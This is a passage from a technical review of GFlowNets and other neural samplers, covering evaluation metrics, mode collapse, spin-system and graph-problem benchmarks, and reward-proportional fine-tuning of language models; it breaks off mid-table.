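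The theoretical guarantees are too loose to fill that gap. One bound on the difference between TV and FCS is below 0.1 only if the sampler's error on every possible batch is less than a fifth of an average batch's probability. Estimating FCS from a limited number of batches adds further uncertainty. The experiments on sets used 32 batches of up to 128 objects, for which the guarantee allows an extra error of 0.43 at 95% confidence. Reducing this to 0.1 would take about 600 batches.

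The choice of batches matters even more. The collapsed network from the earlier example draws the four objects with frequencies 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and its TV is 0.3. A batch that pairs an object it draws with one it misses gives an error between 0.2 and 0.4. But if the batches come from the network's own draws, they contain only the last two objects, and the FCS is 0.03. Da Silva and colleagues took their batches from a fixed policy, which avoids this problem but can still miss any mode that the policy never reaches. If batches are chosen uniformly from a large space, nearly all their objects have low rewards, so they reveal little about the proportions among good ones.

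### Higher scores from the wrong distribution

Da Silva and colleagues then used FCS to test the popular measures. In that experiment, described earlier, two GFlowNet variants had perfect average-reward scores but sampled from the wrong distribution. Both variants address a weakness of ordinary training, which receives a reward only when an object is finished. They divide the log-reward among the building steps so that every step provides a signal. The forward-looking GFlowNet uses a known score for partial objects. The LED-GFlowNet (LED stands for "learning energy decompositions") learns how to divide the log-reward.

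In both methods, the network learns only the part of the flow that the step-by-step rewards do not account for. Call this remaining flow G. If the loss is zero at every step, multiplying the balance conditions along a trajectory gives

G(start) × P_F(τ) = R(x) × G(x) × P_B(τ | x).

Summing over all the trajectories that lead to x shows that the sampler draws x with probability R(x) × G(x) / G(start). This probability is proportional to the reward if G(x) equals 1 for every finished object, which is the same as fixing the final flow to the reward. If the program leaves G(x) free, the loss can be zero for any positive values of G(x).

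On the four-object list, setting G(x) to 12, 6, 4 and 3 produces a uniform sampler, while setting it to 1, 2, 3 and 4 produces one that draws in proportion to the squared reward. Both have zero loss, so more training will not move either towards the target. Different runs can also converge to different distributions, and the results did vary widely between runs.

The experiments compared both methods, trained without fixing G(x), with ordinary trajectory balance, which fixes the final flow. The test problems were the earlier one of choosing 16 items from 32, a similar one with multisets of 8 items drawn from 16 kinds, and designing DNA strings that bind the yeast protein PHO4. The DNA test leaves out the forward-looking method because partial strings have no obvious score.

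On sets and multisets, the two unrestricted variants found more modes during training than trajectory balance, and their best objects had higher rewards. On PHO4, the LED variant found the most modes. The variants' relative mean reward was 100% in every test, compared with 81% to 97% for trajectory balance.

The ranking reversed under FCS on all three problems. Trajectory balance came close to the target proportions, and the unrestricted variants did not. The cap at 100% explains the perfect scores. The squared-reward sampler has an average reward of 3.33, while the target's average is 3. Its uncapped score would be 111%, which would show that something was wrong, but the cap lowers it to 100%. An accurate sampler that draws slightly too many low-reward objects scores less than 100%.

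LED-GFlowNet's original code for the set problem also left the final flow free, so the unrestricted variants tested a setup that had been used in practice. Its lead developer said that this code was based on the forward-looking method's code, and that his other experiments were correct. When da Silva and colleagues reran their tests with the public forward-looking code, they got similar results. This casts doubt on some published comparisons on sets, but it does not show that either method fails when the final flow is fixed.

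Dall'Antonia and colleagues note that the field's experiments are often mainly concerned with finding diverse, high-reward objects. A paper that reports only mode counts and top rewards provides evidence about search but little about sampling in proportion to reward, even if its introduction presents such sampling as the goal. Chen and colleagues do report rank correlations, but their table of set results highlights the better method on every measure except that one.

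*Signal from Structure* (Larouche and Durand, 2026) studies rewards with diminishing returns, where adding an element to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it. The reward for {a, b, c} therefore cannot exceed the reward for {a, b} plus the gain from adding c to the empty set. Their program uses such upper bounds to train on sets it has never scored. They tested it on choosing up to 15 vertices from a 1,000-vertex graph so that the chosen vertices have as many different neighbours as possible.

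With 10,000 reward evaluations, the basic version generally approached the target proportions much faster than ordinary trajectory balance, as measured by FCS. Another version trained only on upper bounds at least as high as the best reward found so far. Its 100 best objects had higher rewards, but it matched the target proportions less closely.

### When better search is what the user wants

This criticism has a reasonable reply. A chemist who plans to test 200 molecules usually removes duplicates and picks the most promising candidates, so it hardly matters whether the sampler draws one molecule twice as often as another. Jain and colleagues recommend diverse candidates because the scores are unreliable and leave out important properties. Finding more chemical families helps with both problems, even if the sampler draws them in the wrong proportions.

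Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks*, explicitly set out to bias the sampler towards high rewards. In the molecule problem, their program estimates the average reward of molecules that contain each building block, and adds a bonus for blocks it has little data on. It then trains the network using only a promising subset of the blocks, and keeps changing the subset to preserve variety. They report higher-reward candidates than existing methods on several design problems, a result relevant to users who want a shortlist.

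If the goal is search, though, the fair comparison is with the best search methods, using the same number of score evaluations. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025), which proposes a rival approach, found that GFlowNets produce diverse molecules but can need more evaluations to find good ones. It notes that GFlowNet studies score 100,000 to 300,000 molecules. Fast docking software can score that many, but its scores can correlate poorly, or not at all, with actual binding. More accurate simulations would take far too long.

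Proportional sampling is also useful when the score is unreliable. Serruya and Katz (2026), in *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks*, generate year-long scenarios of financial crises and score them with a network that predicts stock returns. For two of the three crises they studied, the network's predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average return. They argue that a proportional sampler is less likely than a reward maximizer to exploit such errors. In several cases, the scenarios from their reinforcement learning baselines correlated negatively with the real crises. They evaluate severity, diversity and realism, but not whether the sampler matched its target distribution. A sampler that draws high-reward objects too often loses some of the protection that proportional sampling is meant to provide.

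## Hard graph problems and spin systems

The target distribution of a large molecule problem can't be listed. Statistical physics has problems that are just as large but much better understood, so researchers can use them to check a sampler's proportions without listing the configurations. A standard example is the Ising model, a grid of sites that each carry a spin of +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins lower the energy E when they agree. Each configuration has probability exp(−E/T)/Z, where T is the temperature and Z is the normalizing constant, so the reward is exp(−E/T). A 24 × 24 grid has about 2.5 × 10^173 configurations, yet physicists have an exact formula for its Z. At low temperatures there are two modes, one with most spins at +1 and one with most at −1, and each should have half the probability.

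### Three other kinds of neural sampler

An autoregressive network sets the variables one at a time in a fixed order. It learns the probability of each value given all the earlier ones:

q(s) = q(s₁) × q(s₂ | s₁) × … × q(s_N | s₁, …, s_{N−1}).

Each configuration has only one trajectory, so the program can compute its probability exactly. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Solving Statistical Mechanics Using Variational Autoregressive Networks*, trained such networks to minimize the variational free energy. This is the average, over the network's own draws, of

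E(s) + T ln q(s).

A network can be trained to sample from a target Boltzmann distribution by lowering the average of E(x) + T ln q(x) over its own draws, where E(x) is the energy of configuration x, T is the temperature and q(x) is the probability that the network draws x. The energy term favours good configurations, and the log-probability term favours spreading the draws out. The average equals −T ln Z plus T times the KL divergence of the network from the target, where Z is the target's normalising constant. Since Z does not depend on the network, lowering the average also lowers the divergence. Training needs no samples from the target because the average is taken over the network's draws.

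Wu and colleagues tested the method on a system of 20 spins with random interactions between every pair, which is small enough to list all 1,048,576 configurations. The network's free energy was indistinguishable from the exact value. On a problem with 100 spins and four modes, they started training at a high temperature and lowered it gradually, and the final network generated samples from all four modes.

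A diffusion sampler starts from random noise and cleans it up over many steps, each of which can change many variables. The network learns the probabilities of these steps. A fixed noise process works in reverse, randomizing a finished configuration step by step, and plays the same role as a fixed backward policy in a GFlowNet. Many paths lead to the same configuration, so the program cannot compute the configuration's exact probability.

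DiffUCO, a 2024 method, minimizes the KL divergence between whole paths, which is never smaller than the divergence between finished configurations. It had to keep every step in memory during training, which limited the number of steps. *Scalable Discrete Diffusion Samplers* (Sanokowski, Berghammer and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, introduces two training methods that avoid this. One uses reinforcement learning to minimize the divergence averaged under the sampler, and the other uses importance weights to minimize the divergence averaged under the target.

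In a continuous-time jump process, a configuration stays the same for a random period, and then one site changes its value. The network learns a rate r for each possible change, so that the change happens within a very short time h with probability about r × h. LEAPS (2025) is one such sampler. He, Blessing and colleagues (2026) introduced another, DIG-IN, in *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces*. In the main version of DIG-IN, every site starts hidden, and the process reveals the sites one at a time in random order. The network only has to learn the probability of each value at a hidden site, given the sites already visible.

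DIG-IN gets its training labels from the energy function. The program takes a finished configuration and calculates how likely each value of a site would be if all the other sites stayed the same. In an Ising model at T = 2, a spin with four upward neighbours contributes an energy of −4 if it points up and +4 if it points down, so it points up with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98. The program then hides some of the sites and trains the network to predict 0.98 from the others. The loss is the cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between predicted probabilities and labels.

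These labels take little computation on a grid, because changing one spin affects only a few terms of the energy. If the score comes from a black box, the program must evaluate every possible single change separately. For a configuration of 625 two-valued sites, that takes 626 evaluations, one for the configuration itself and one for each change.

### Why some losses tolerate a missing mode

The divergence averaged under the sampler is called the reverse KL, and the one averaged under the target is the forward KL. Suppose an Ising model has two equally likely modes, up and down, and a sampler is perfect within each mode but draws the down mode with probability ε instead of one half. The divergences are then

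reverse KL = ln 2 + ε ln ε + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε),

forward KL = −ln 2 − ½ ln[ε(1 − ε)].

| Probability of the down mode, ε | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.04 |
| 0.000001 | 0.69 | 6.21 | 0.000004 |
| 0 | 0.69 | infinite | 1 |

Losing the down mode completely raises the reverse KL by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, regardless of system size. In a grid of 625 spins, that is about 0.001 per spin, so a network can often lower the reverse KL more by improving its accuracy within the mode it already samples. The forward KL grows without limit as ε approaches zero, because half the weight in its average falls on configurations that the sampler hardly ever draws.

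*Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems* (Ciarella, Trinquier and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in a model where every spin interacts equally with every other. Training with the reverse KL could end at the correct solution or at either of two collapsed ones. The collapsed solutions dominated, and the correct one seemed to become harder to reach as the number of spins grew. A network of the same type could represent both modes when trained on samples from the target. Gradual cooling probably helped Wu's network avoid collapse by letting it learn all four modes before high barriers separated them.

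To train with the forward KL, a program can get approximate target samples by cooling in stages or by reweighting the sampler's own draws.

### Importance weights and the modes nobody drew

The weights R(x)/q(x) used to compute the effective sample size are called importance weights, and they can also correct a sampler's proportions. If ε is 0.1 in the example above, the sampler draws the down mode a fifth as often as it should. Each draw from the down mode then gets nine times the weight of a draw from the up mode, which restores the correct proportions.

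The correction makes estimates noisier, and the effective sample size measures how much. Here it equals 4ε(1 − ε) as a fraction of the number of draws. At ε = 0.1, 100 weighted draws are worth about 36 independent draws from the target, and at ε = 0.01 they are worth about four.

When the sampler stops drawing the down mode, the measured effective sample size jumps back to 1 and doesn't reveal the missing mode, as in the earlier four-object example. In practice, this happens before ε reaches zero. If ε is one in a million, 10,000 draws have a 99% chance of missing the down mode, and the measured effective sample size is then 1 instead of the true 0.000004.

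He and colleagues compared DIG-IN with several other samplers, including LEAPS and two earlier diffusion samplers called MDNS and PDNS. On a 25 × 25 Ising grid at a low temperature, the results were:

| Sampler | Effective sample size | Error in ln Z | TV between the sampler's and the target's mode proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDNS | 0.98 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| PDNS | 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| LEAPS | 0.00 | 10.7 | 0.02 |
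| DIG-IN | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

MDNS and PDNS found only one of the two modes, yet their effective sample sizes were almost perfect. The error in ln Z reveals the missing mode: it equals ln 2 because their weights account for only half of Z. LEAPS drew both modes in nearly the right proportions, but its estimate of Z was off by a factor of more than 40,000, which He and colleagues attribute to unstable training. On a 16 × 16 grid whose sites take three values, MDNS missed two of the three modes despite an effective sample size of 0.94, while DIG-IN again found them all.

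DIG-IN uses importance weights during training as well. Early on, a few configurations could have enormous weights and dominate the loss, so DIG-IN raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. It picks the highest power that keeps the effective sample size above a chosen level. For example, weights of 1 and 100 become 1 and 10 at a power of one half. The DIG-IN paper proves that this softened training still converges to the target under certain conditions, including exact fitting and a sampler that gives every configuration a positive probability. It acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover everything in the experiments.

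Samplers for these grids have improved rapidly. In 2025, the best sampler from Sanokowski and colleagues, which used the forward KL, had an effective sample size of about 0.01 on a 24 × 24 grid at the critical temperature, where correlations stretch across the whole grid. DiffUCO, trained with the reverse KL, produced only configurations with all spins up or all spins down. In 2026, DIG-IN reached an effective sample size of 0.98 on the slightly larger grid, although the two set-ups differ.

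Regular grids are an easy test, however, because their two or three modes are symmetric copies of each other, and an algorithm from 1987 already moves between them quickly by changing whole clusters of sites at once.

### Independent sets

Graph problems lack this regularity. The maximum independent set problem asks for the largest independent set in a graph. The GFlowNet study by Zhang and colleagues used randomly generated graphs of a type known to be difficult, with 200 to 300 vertices in the small set and 800 to 1,200 in the large one. It also used SATLIB, a collection of graphs derived from logic problems. The table shows how far the average set size fell short of KaMIS, a specialized classical solver:

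| Test set | GFlowNet | PPO (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Small graphs | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Large graphs | 13.1% | 25.1% |
| SATLIB | 0.6% | 1.1% |

These 2023 results beat the other learned methods in the study, but later samplers have done better. On graphs of the same type and size, the best diffusion sampler from Sanokowski and colleagues found sets averaging 19.62 vertices on small graphs and 39.97 on large ones. The general-purpose solver Gurobi averaged 20.13 and 42.51, so the sampler fell short by 2.5% and 6.0%. Taking the best of 150 draws for each graph reduced the shortfall to less than 1% for both sizes. Gurobi had only two minutes for each large graph, so its sets may not be the largest possible. KaMIS averaged 43.15 on the large graphs in the earlier study.

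Their experiments also give some idea of how much coverage helps an optimizer. On small graphs, the network trained with the forward KL had a lower average than the one trained with the reverse KL (19.27 versus 19.62), but the best of 150 draws was about the same for both (20.05 versus 20.02). On large graphs, the reverse KL was better by both measures.

All these figures measure solution quality, which is very weak evidence of sampling accuracy. Suppose a graph has one independent set of 20 vertices and 1,000 sets of 19, and the reward is exp(size). A perfect sampler would draw the largest set only about 0.3% of the time. A sampler that always returned that set would get the best benchmark score, but its total variation distance from the target would be 0.997.

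The building process in the GFlowNet study can only produce maximal independent sets, those with no room for another vertex. This matters if the target includes every independent set, as in many physics and counting problems, but not in a search for the largest set, which is always maximal. The path graph 1–2–3 has five independent sets: the empty set, {1}, {2}, {3} and {1,3}. Only {2} and {1,3} are maximal. With a reward of exp(size), the other three should have 39% of the probability, so even a perfectly trained network would have a total variation distance of 0.39 from the full target.

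Zhang and colleagues also trained with the forward-looking loss, which yields correct samples only if the program fixes the final flow. Their tables list set sizes and running times, which do not show whether the networks drew sets in the right proportions.

### Spin glasses

A spin glass is an Ising model with random interactions. Some neighbouring spins lower the energy by agreeing and others by disagreeing, and usually no configuration can satisfy every pair. The modes then follow no simple pattern, so spin glasses are a much harder test than a regular grid.

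Researchers often combine a network with Monte Carlo moves here. In sequential tempering, the program first collects samples at a high temperature, where ordinary Monte Carlo works well, and trains an autoregressive network on them. It then lowers the temperature slightly and uses the network to propose completely new configurations. It accepts a move from x to x′ with probability

min(1, [R(x′) q(x)] / [R(x) q(x′)]).

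The accepted configurations become training data for the next temperature. Because the network learns from approximate target samples, this procedure minimizes the forward KL. The acceptance rule corrects the network's errors if the chain runs long enough.

The method worked well for Ciarella and colleagues on a two-dimensional glass with 100 spins. The network's proposals had an acceptance rate close to one at every temperature. At T = 0.67, local Monte Carlo needed about 0.12 seconds on a laptop to produce an independent configuration, and the network needed about 0.001. Training took five minutes at each temperature, long enough for local Monte Carlo to produce about 2,500 independent configurations. The method also worked on a three-dimensional glass with 125 spins. But ordinary software could easily find the lowest-energy states of these two systems, and Ciarella and colleagues suspected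 that both systems were too small to be really hard.

In October 2025, Del Bono, Ricci-Tersenghi and Zamponi ran a larger test in *Demonstrating Real Advantage of Machine-Learning-Enhanced Monte Carlo for Combinatorial Optimization*. They used sequential tempering, which they call global annealing, to find the lowest-energy states of three-dimensional glasses, alternating the network's proposals with ordinary single-spin moves. The main baselines were simulated annealing, which runs local Monte Carlo while lowering the temperature, and population annealing, which also copies low-energy configurations and discards others. All three methods cooled 131,072 configurations from T = 1.92 to T = 0.1 on the same type of graphics processor, and the running times included training.

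With 1,000 spins, global annealing beat simulated annealing on both systems used to compare them. Population annealing was faster than global annealing on most of 200 random systems, mainly because it needed no training. But on some of the hardest, it failed to reach a 90% success rate within about 550 seconds, while global annealing was more consistent. On ten systems with 2,744 spins, global annealing was clearly faster. Its slowest case took less than 3,000 seconds, while the fastest case for population annealing took more than 2,000. Global annealing used the same settings for both sizes. Population annealing normally needs a larger population for larger systems, but tripling the population did not improve its results for a given running time.

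This is good evidence that learning can help with a hard optimization problem. However, without the single-spin moves, global annealing almost never found the lowest energy in a hard system of 1,000 spins.

The evidence on sampling is weaker. In one of these systems, Del Bono and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of configurations and used a much longer run of population annealing as a reference. Global annealing matched this reference poorly at intermediate temperatures. At low temperatures, it reproduced the relative weights of the modes better than a shorter run of population annealing did. The team considers how well global annealing works as a sampler an open question.

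### Colouring random graphs

Random graph colouring is a more demanding test of sampling, because theory predicts where it becomes hard. Ciarella and colleagues used random graphs with 250 vertices, ten colours and an average of 40 neighbours per vertex. The energy is the number of edges whose ends have the same colour. A random colouring has conflicts on 10% of the edges. For very large graphs, theory predicts conflicts on 3.9% of the edges at T = 1 and 1.5% at T = 0.5. Below T = 0.177, the number of modes grows exponentially with the size of the graph, and so does the time local Monte Carlo needs to sample properly.

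To check results below this temperature, the team used quiet planting, which picks a colouring first and then builds a random graph around it. This makes the colouring a typical draw from that graph's target distribution, and in this problem the graphs have the same statistical properties as ordinary random graphs. A local Monte Carlo run started from this correct sample then shows how the system should behave.

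Networks trained with the forward KL had the best possible conditions, since they learned from correct samples from long Monte Carlo runs. At T = 1, a network trained on 100,000 samples proposed acceptable configurations, but one trained on 1,000 had an acceptance rate close to zero on configurations outside its training set. As the temperature fell, the networks produced colourings with too many conflicts, and the acceptance rate dropped exponentially with 1/T. By T = 0.5 the method had failed. Sequential tempering breaks down for the same reason, since each stage needs good samples from the one before.

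Networks trained with the reverse KL failed in another way, by collapsing onto a small part of the space. Down to T = 0.3, their colourings had about the right number of conflicts and the acceptance rate stayed high, but the chain kept proposing similar configurations and never moved far from where it started. At lower temperatures, the colourings also had too many conflicts.

So the networks failed at much higher temperatures than local Monte Carlo did. Ordinary single-vertex moves could still produce correct samples at T = 0.5, and even at T = 0.3. The team tried larger networks, but these overfitted, and regularization to prevent this made the results worse. A graph neural network did not help either. Because the ten colours are interchangeable, each colouring has 3.6 million equivalent versions, but removing this symmetry made little difference.

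These experiments used fairly simple networks and at most 100,000 training samples, so a newer method might do better. For example, DIG-IN's energy-based labels provide much more information per configuration. But its main tests are on regular grids, alloys, small molecules and control tasks, none of which has the exponentially many modes of a hard colouring problem.

*Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (2026) also reports discouraging results on a simpler task, finding a single valid colouring of a 40-vertex graph with three colours. Random graphs are expected to become impossible to colour with three colours at an average of about 4.69 neighbours per vertex. The networks failed on much easier graphs, which a classical program could solve trivially by trying colours and undoing its mistakes. The test required only one valid colouring, so a sampler would face at least as hard a task. *Benchmarking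 Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified benchmark for comparing such networks with classical heuristics.

### Does learning remove the difficulty?

Small errors in a network's log-probability become much more serious as a system grows. If the log-probability is wrong by an average of 0.05 per variable and the errors add up, a typical importance weight for 100 variables is wrong by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. The factor is about 270,000 for 250 variables and about 10^59 for 2,744. If the network proposes whole configurations, almost none of them will then be accepted, so its error per variable has to shrink as the system grows. Single-spin moves avoid this problem because each changes only a few terms of the energy, which helps explain why global annealing needs them.

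Training can also slow down at the same temperatures as ordinary Monte Carlo. Del Bono, Ricci-Tersenghi and Zamponi (2025), in *Performance of machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo in sampling from simple statistical physics models*, analysed a simple autoregressive network on the model where every spin interacts equally with every other. They proved that gradient descent slows down at this model's critical temperature, as local Monte Carlo does. Ciarella and colleagues had reported no such slowdown, but they analysed the best possible network, not the time needed to train it.

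Learning therefore often moves the difficulty from sampling to training. That can still be worthwhile if one network has many uses. He and colleagues trained a single DIG-IN network for a 50 × 50 Ising grid across a range of temperatures and external fields, and it sampled accurately at all 81 combinations they tested. Learning can also reduce the total work, as it did for the larger spin glasses, when the target has a structure that the network can represent. The existing experiments show neither benefit for hard colouring problems.

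No efficient method can learn to sample accurately from every spin system, assuming standard cryptography is secure. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (2026) describes a family of Ising models for which every efficient learner fails, even one that knows every interaction and has many correct samples to learn from. The interactions in these models are just stronger than a threshold below which efficient learning is possible, with strength measured by the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the interaction matrix. Any efficient learner for these models must either produce disguised copies of its training samples or often draw configurations that have almost no probability under the target.

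## Language models trained to sample in proportion to reward

Most language models are autoregressive networks, which build a text by adding one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time to the end. Each text therefore has only one trajectory, so there is no backward policy to choose. The finished object may be an answer or a reasoning chain, which is the steps a model writes before its answer.

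### The target behind ordinary tuning

Developers usually start with a base model π₀, trained to imitate a large body of text, and tune it with reinforcement learning. Each finished text y gets a score r(y), such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual KL-regularized objective is to find the model π that maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β × KL(π‖π₀).

The first term is the average score of the model's own texts. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, and β sets its size. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) includes a short derivation of the optimum. Let

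π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all texts. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β × KL(π‖π\*).

Only the divergence depends on the model, as with the variational free energy of a spin system, so the best possible model is π\*. Ordinary tuning therefore also aims at a reward-proportional target, where the reward of a text y is its base probability times exp(r(y)/β) and β is the temperature. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat this as updating a prior, π₀, on evidence about which texts are good. They also observe that maximizing the score without a penalty turns the model into a degenerate distribution.

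Suppose a base model gives two different correct answers to a question with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01, and is wrong the rest of the time. At β = 1, the target probabilities of the correct answers are 0.21 and 0.02. At β = 0.1, they are 0.90 and 0.10, and wrong answers have almost no probability.

### Why tuned models lose variety

Tuned models give very similar answers, which is puzzling if the optimum is a spread-out distribution. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, note that a tuned model's advantage over its base model often shrinks or vanishes when both get many attempts at a problem. They attribute this to the penalty, because it is a reverse KL divergence, which allows the model to miss modes.

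GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, disagree. A flexible enough model can match a target with many modes under either direction of the KL divergence, so they looked at the target itself. For two texts, the formula for π\* gives

log [π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

If two texts are equally likely under the base model and their scores differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, the optimum makes the higher-scoring text e^100 times as likely as the other, or about 10^43 times. If their scores are equal, β doesn't affect the ratio of their probabilities. In the example above, the first correct answer stays nine times as likely as the second, however weak the penalty. A forward KL penalty gives a different family of optimal distributions, but answers with equal scores still keep their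 base ratio.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove the apparently opposite result, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof correctly shows that π\* gives a positive probability to everything the base model can produce, but a positive probability can be so small, such as 10^−43, that the text will never appear in practice.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes dropping the KL penalty (β = 0), which leaves plain reward maximization, as a common choice for tasks with checkable answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the goal of maximizing the average score, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each score by the model's current probability of that outcome. Rarer outcomes then earn more credit for the same score,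 and all outcomes earn equal credit when their probabilities are proportional to their scores.

A concentrated target does not explain all of the lost variety, however. GX-Chen's team tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers a score of 1. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the base model also favours. But the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between the two answers. Unless that ratio was already extreme, training removed more variety than the target required, and any run that settled on 2 came to favour the answer that the optimum makes less likely.

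In *MaD-RL*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues provide similar evidence. They first trained Qwen3-4B to write its solutions to maths problems in five languages about equally often, then tuned it with a reward for correctness alone and a KL penalty. It then wrote mostly in Chinese on one set of problems and mostly in Spanish on another. With scores of 0 and 1 and a small β, the target share of each language on a problem is roughly proportional to its starting share times its accuracy. If Chinese and Hindi started with equal shares, and 90% of Chinese solutions and 60% of Hindi ones were correct, the target would still contain two Hindi solutions for every three Chinese ones.

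A concentrated target can explain the collapse when scores differ and β is small, but when all correct answers score the same, some of the collapse must come from training. One likely cause is the loop that makes GFlowNets miss modes. Each update trains the model on a small group of its own answers, which usually contains no rare ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target by raising the scores of good but rare answers. In the example with β = 0.1, adding 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22, to the score of the rarer correct answer makes both equally likely. The new target is uniform over good answers, so it isn't proportional to the original reward. With this target, many runs drew 1 and 2 about equally often. They also tested Qwen3-1.7B on creative questions against GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question. The average number of distinct kinds of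 answer was 4.0 with GRPO and between 4.1 and 4.6 with the new target. A measure based on differences in meaning did not improve.

### Tuning with a balance loss

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) were the first to fine-tune language models as GFlowNets, in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. They used a form of subtrajectory balance and trained on texts sampled from the model, texts sampled at a different temperature, and stored texts from earlier.

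Their first test is one of the few direct checks of a language model's calibration. They asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. The original model's KL divergence from the uniform distribution was 3.37. Tuning with PPO produced mostly valid numbers but left them heavily skewed. GFlowNet tuning reduced the divergence to 0.0000975. If that figure comes from the 512,000 draws they plotted, it is about what a perfect sampler would get by chance. However, the task has only about a hundred possible outputs, so training can visit all of them many times.

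The main use they intended was reasoning. Given a question and its known answer, they set the reward of a reasoning chain to the base model's joint probability of the question, chain and answer. The target is then the posterior distribution over chains that explain the answer. A language model can't sample from this distribution directly, because it generates the chain before the answer.

On sums with a calculator that handles two numbers at a time, they trained GPT-J on 50 worked examples and 1,000 questions with answers:

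| Method | Accuracy with three numbers | Accuracy with five numbers (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 72.1% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet tuning | 95.2% | 40.7% |

The advantage was greatest when data were scarce. In classifying film reviews as objective or subjective, GFlowNet tuning reached 71.4% accuracy with ten labelled examples, compared with 64.3% for supervised tuning. With fifty examples, it was slightly behind, at 87.7% compared with 89.7%. The sampled chains are therefore useful, but these accuracies don't measure how closely the chains' frequencies match the posterior.

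### Longer reasoning

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied trajectory balance to reasoning chains of up to 8,000 tokens. They tuned Qwen2.5 models on maths problems and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters on programming problems. The maths columns are averages over six benchmarks:

| Method | Maths, 7 billion parameters | Maths, 32 billion parameters | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
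|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% |

On problems from the AMC 2023 contest, though, FlowRL did worse than both GRPO and PPO at both model sizes. To measure diversity, the team had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate how varied the solutions to contest problems were. FlowRL's rating was nearly double that of PPO, the next best method.

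It is less clear what distribution FlowRL aims for. A log-probability summed over thousands of tokens made training unstable, so the team divided it by the length of the text, |y|. Leaving out a weight for outdated samples, the loss is

( log Z + (1/|y|) log [π(y)/π₀(y)] − 15 r̂(y) )²,

where r̂ is the score after rescaling within a group of answers. Setting this to zero gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp( |y| × (15 r̂(y) − log Z) ).

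The length now multiplies the exponent. If the inner bracket is 0.01, a 500-token solution becomes about 150 times as likely as under the base model, and a 1,000-token solution about 22,000 times as likely. If all the solutions have the same length, the division has the same effect as dividing the temperature by the number of tokens, which makes the target far more concentrated. Training stops long before the loss reaches zero, so the tuned model may be far from both this distribution and the intended one.

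FlowRL trains a small network to estimate log Z for each question. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced that network's output with random noise, and average accuracy on the maths problems rose from 35.6% to 36.2%. This fits the earlier result that, when a sampler trains on its own draws, the estimate of Z mainly reduces noise in the updates. It also means that good accuracy isn't evidence that the model has learned Z. In FlowRL's training logs, 55 of 421 updates had gradients above a million.

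GFlowRL instead estimates log Z from the group of answers that training has already drawn for the question. A 14-billion-parameter coding model trained with this method reached a Codeforces rating of 2048, 144 points above FlowRL. The method also worked on a 235-billion-parameter model. GFlowRL keeps the division by length, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their result about the correct target holds only without it. They expect this division to have a mild effect when answers have similar lengths.

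### Identical openings and texts that are too short

Models tuned with balance losses can still collapse. In *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, Wang, Lu and Wang (2026) describe two common patterns, prefix collapse, where texts differ at the end but share nearly identical openings, and a bias towards texts that are too short or too long. They suggest that these patterns arise because a score that arrives only at the end gives little information about which opening was good, and because replaying high-scoring texts trains the model on a very small part of the space.

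They propose one remedy for each cause. The first, RapTB, keeps ordinary trajectory balance for the whole text and adds a loss for every opening. It estimates an opening's value from the scores that the same text reaches later. The extra loss generally isn't zero at the correct distribution, so it can pull the model somewhat away from that distribution. The second, SubM, fills the replay store with high-scoring texts that differ in content and length.

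One of their tests has a list of all the right answers. A model must write an arithmetic expression that equals 24, and by their coverage figures there are about 6,400 correct ones. They tuned Llama-3.2-1B with several combinations of loss and replay:

| Texts replayed | Loss | Distinct correct expressions found | Outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | Trajectory balance | 5 | 100% |
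| High-scoring | RapTB | 247 | 99.1% |
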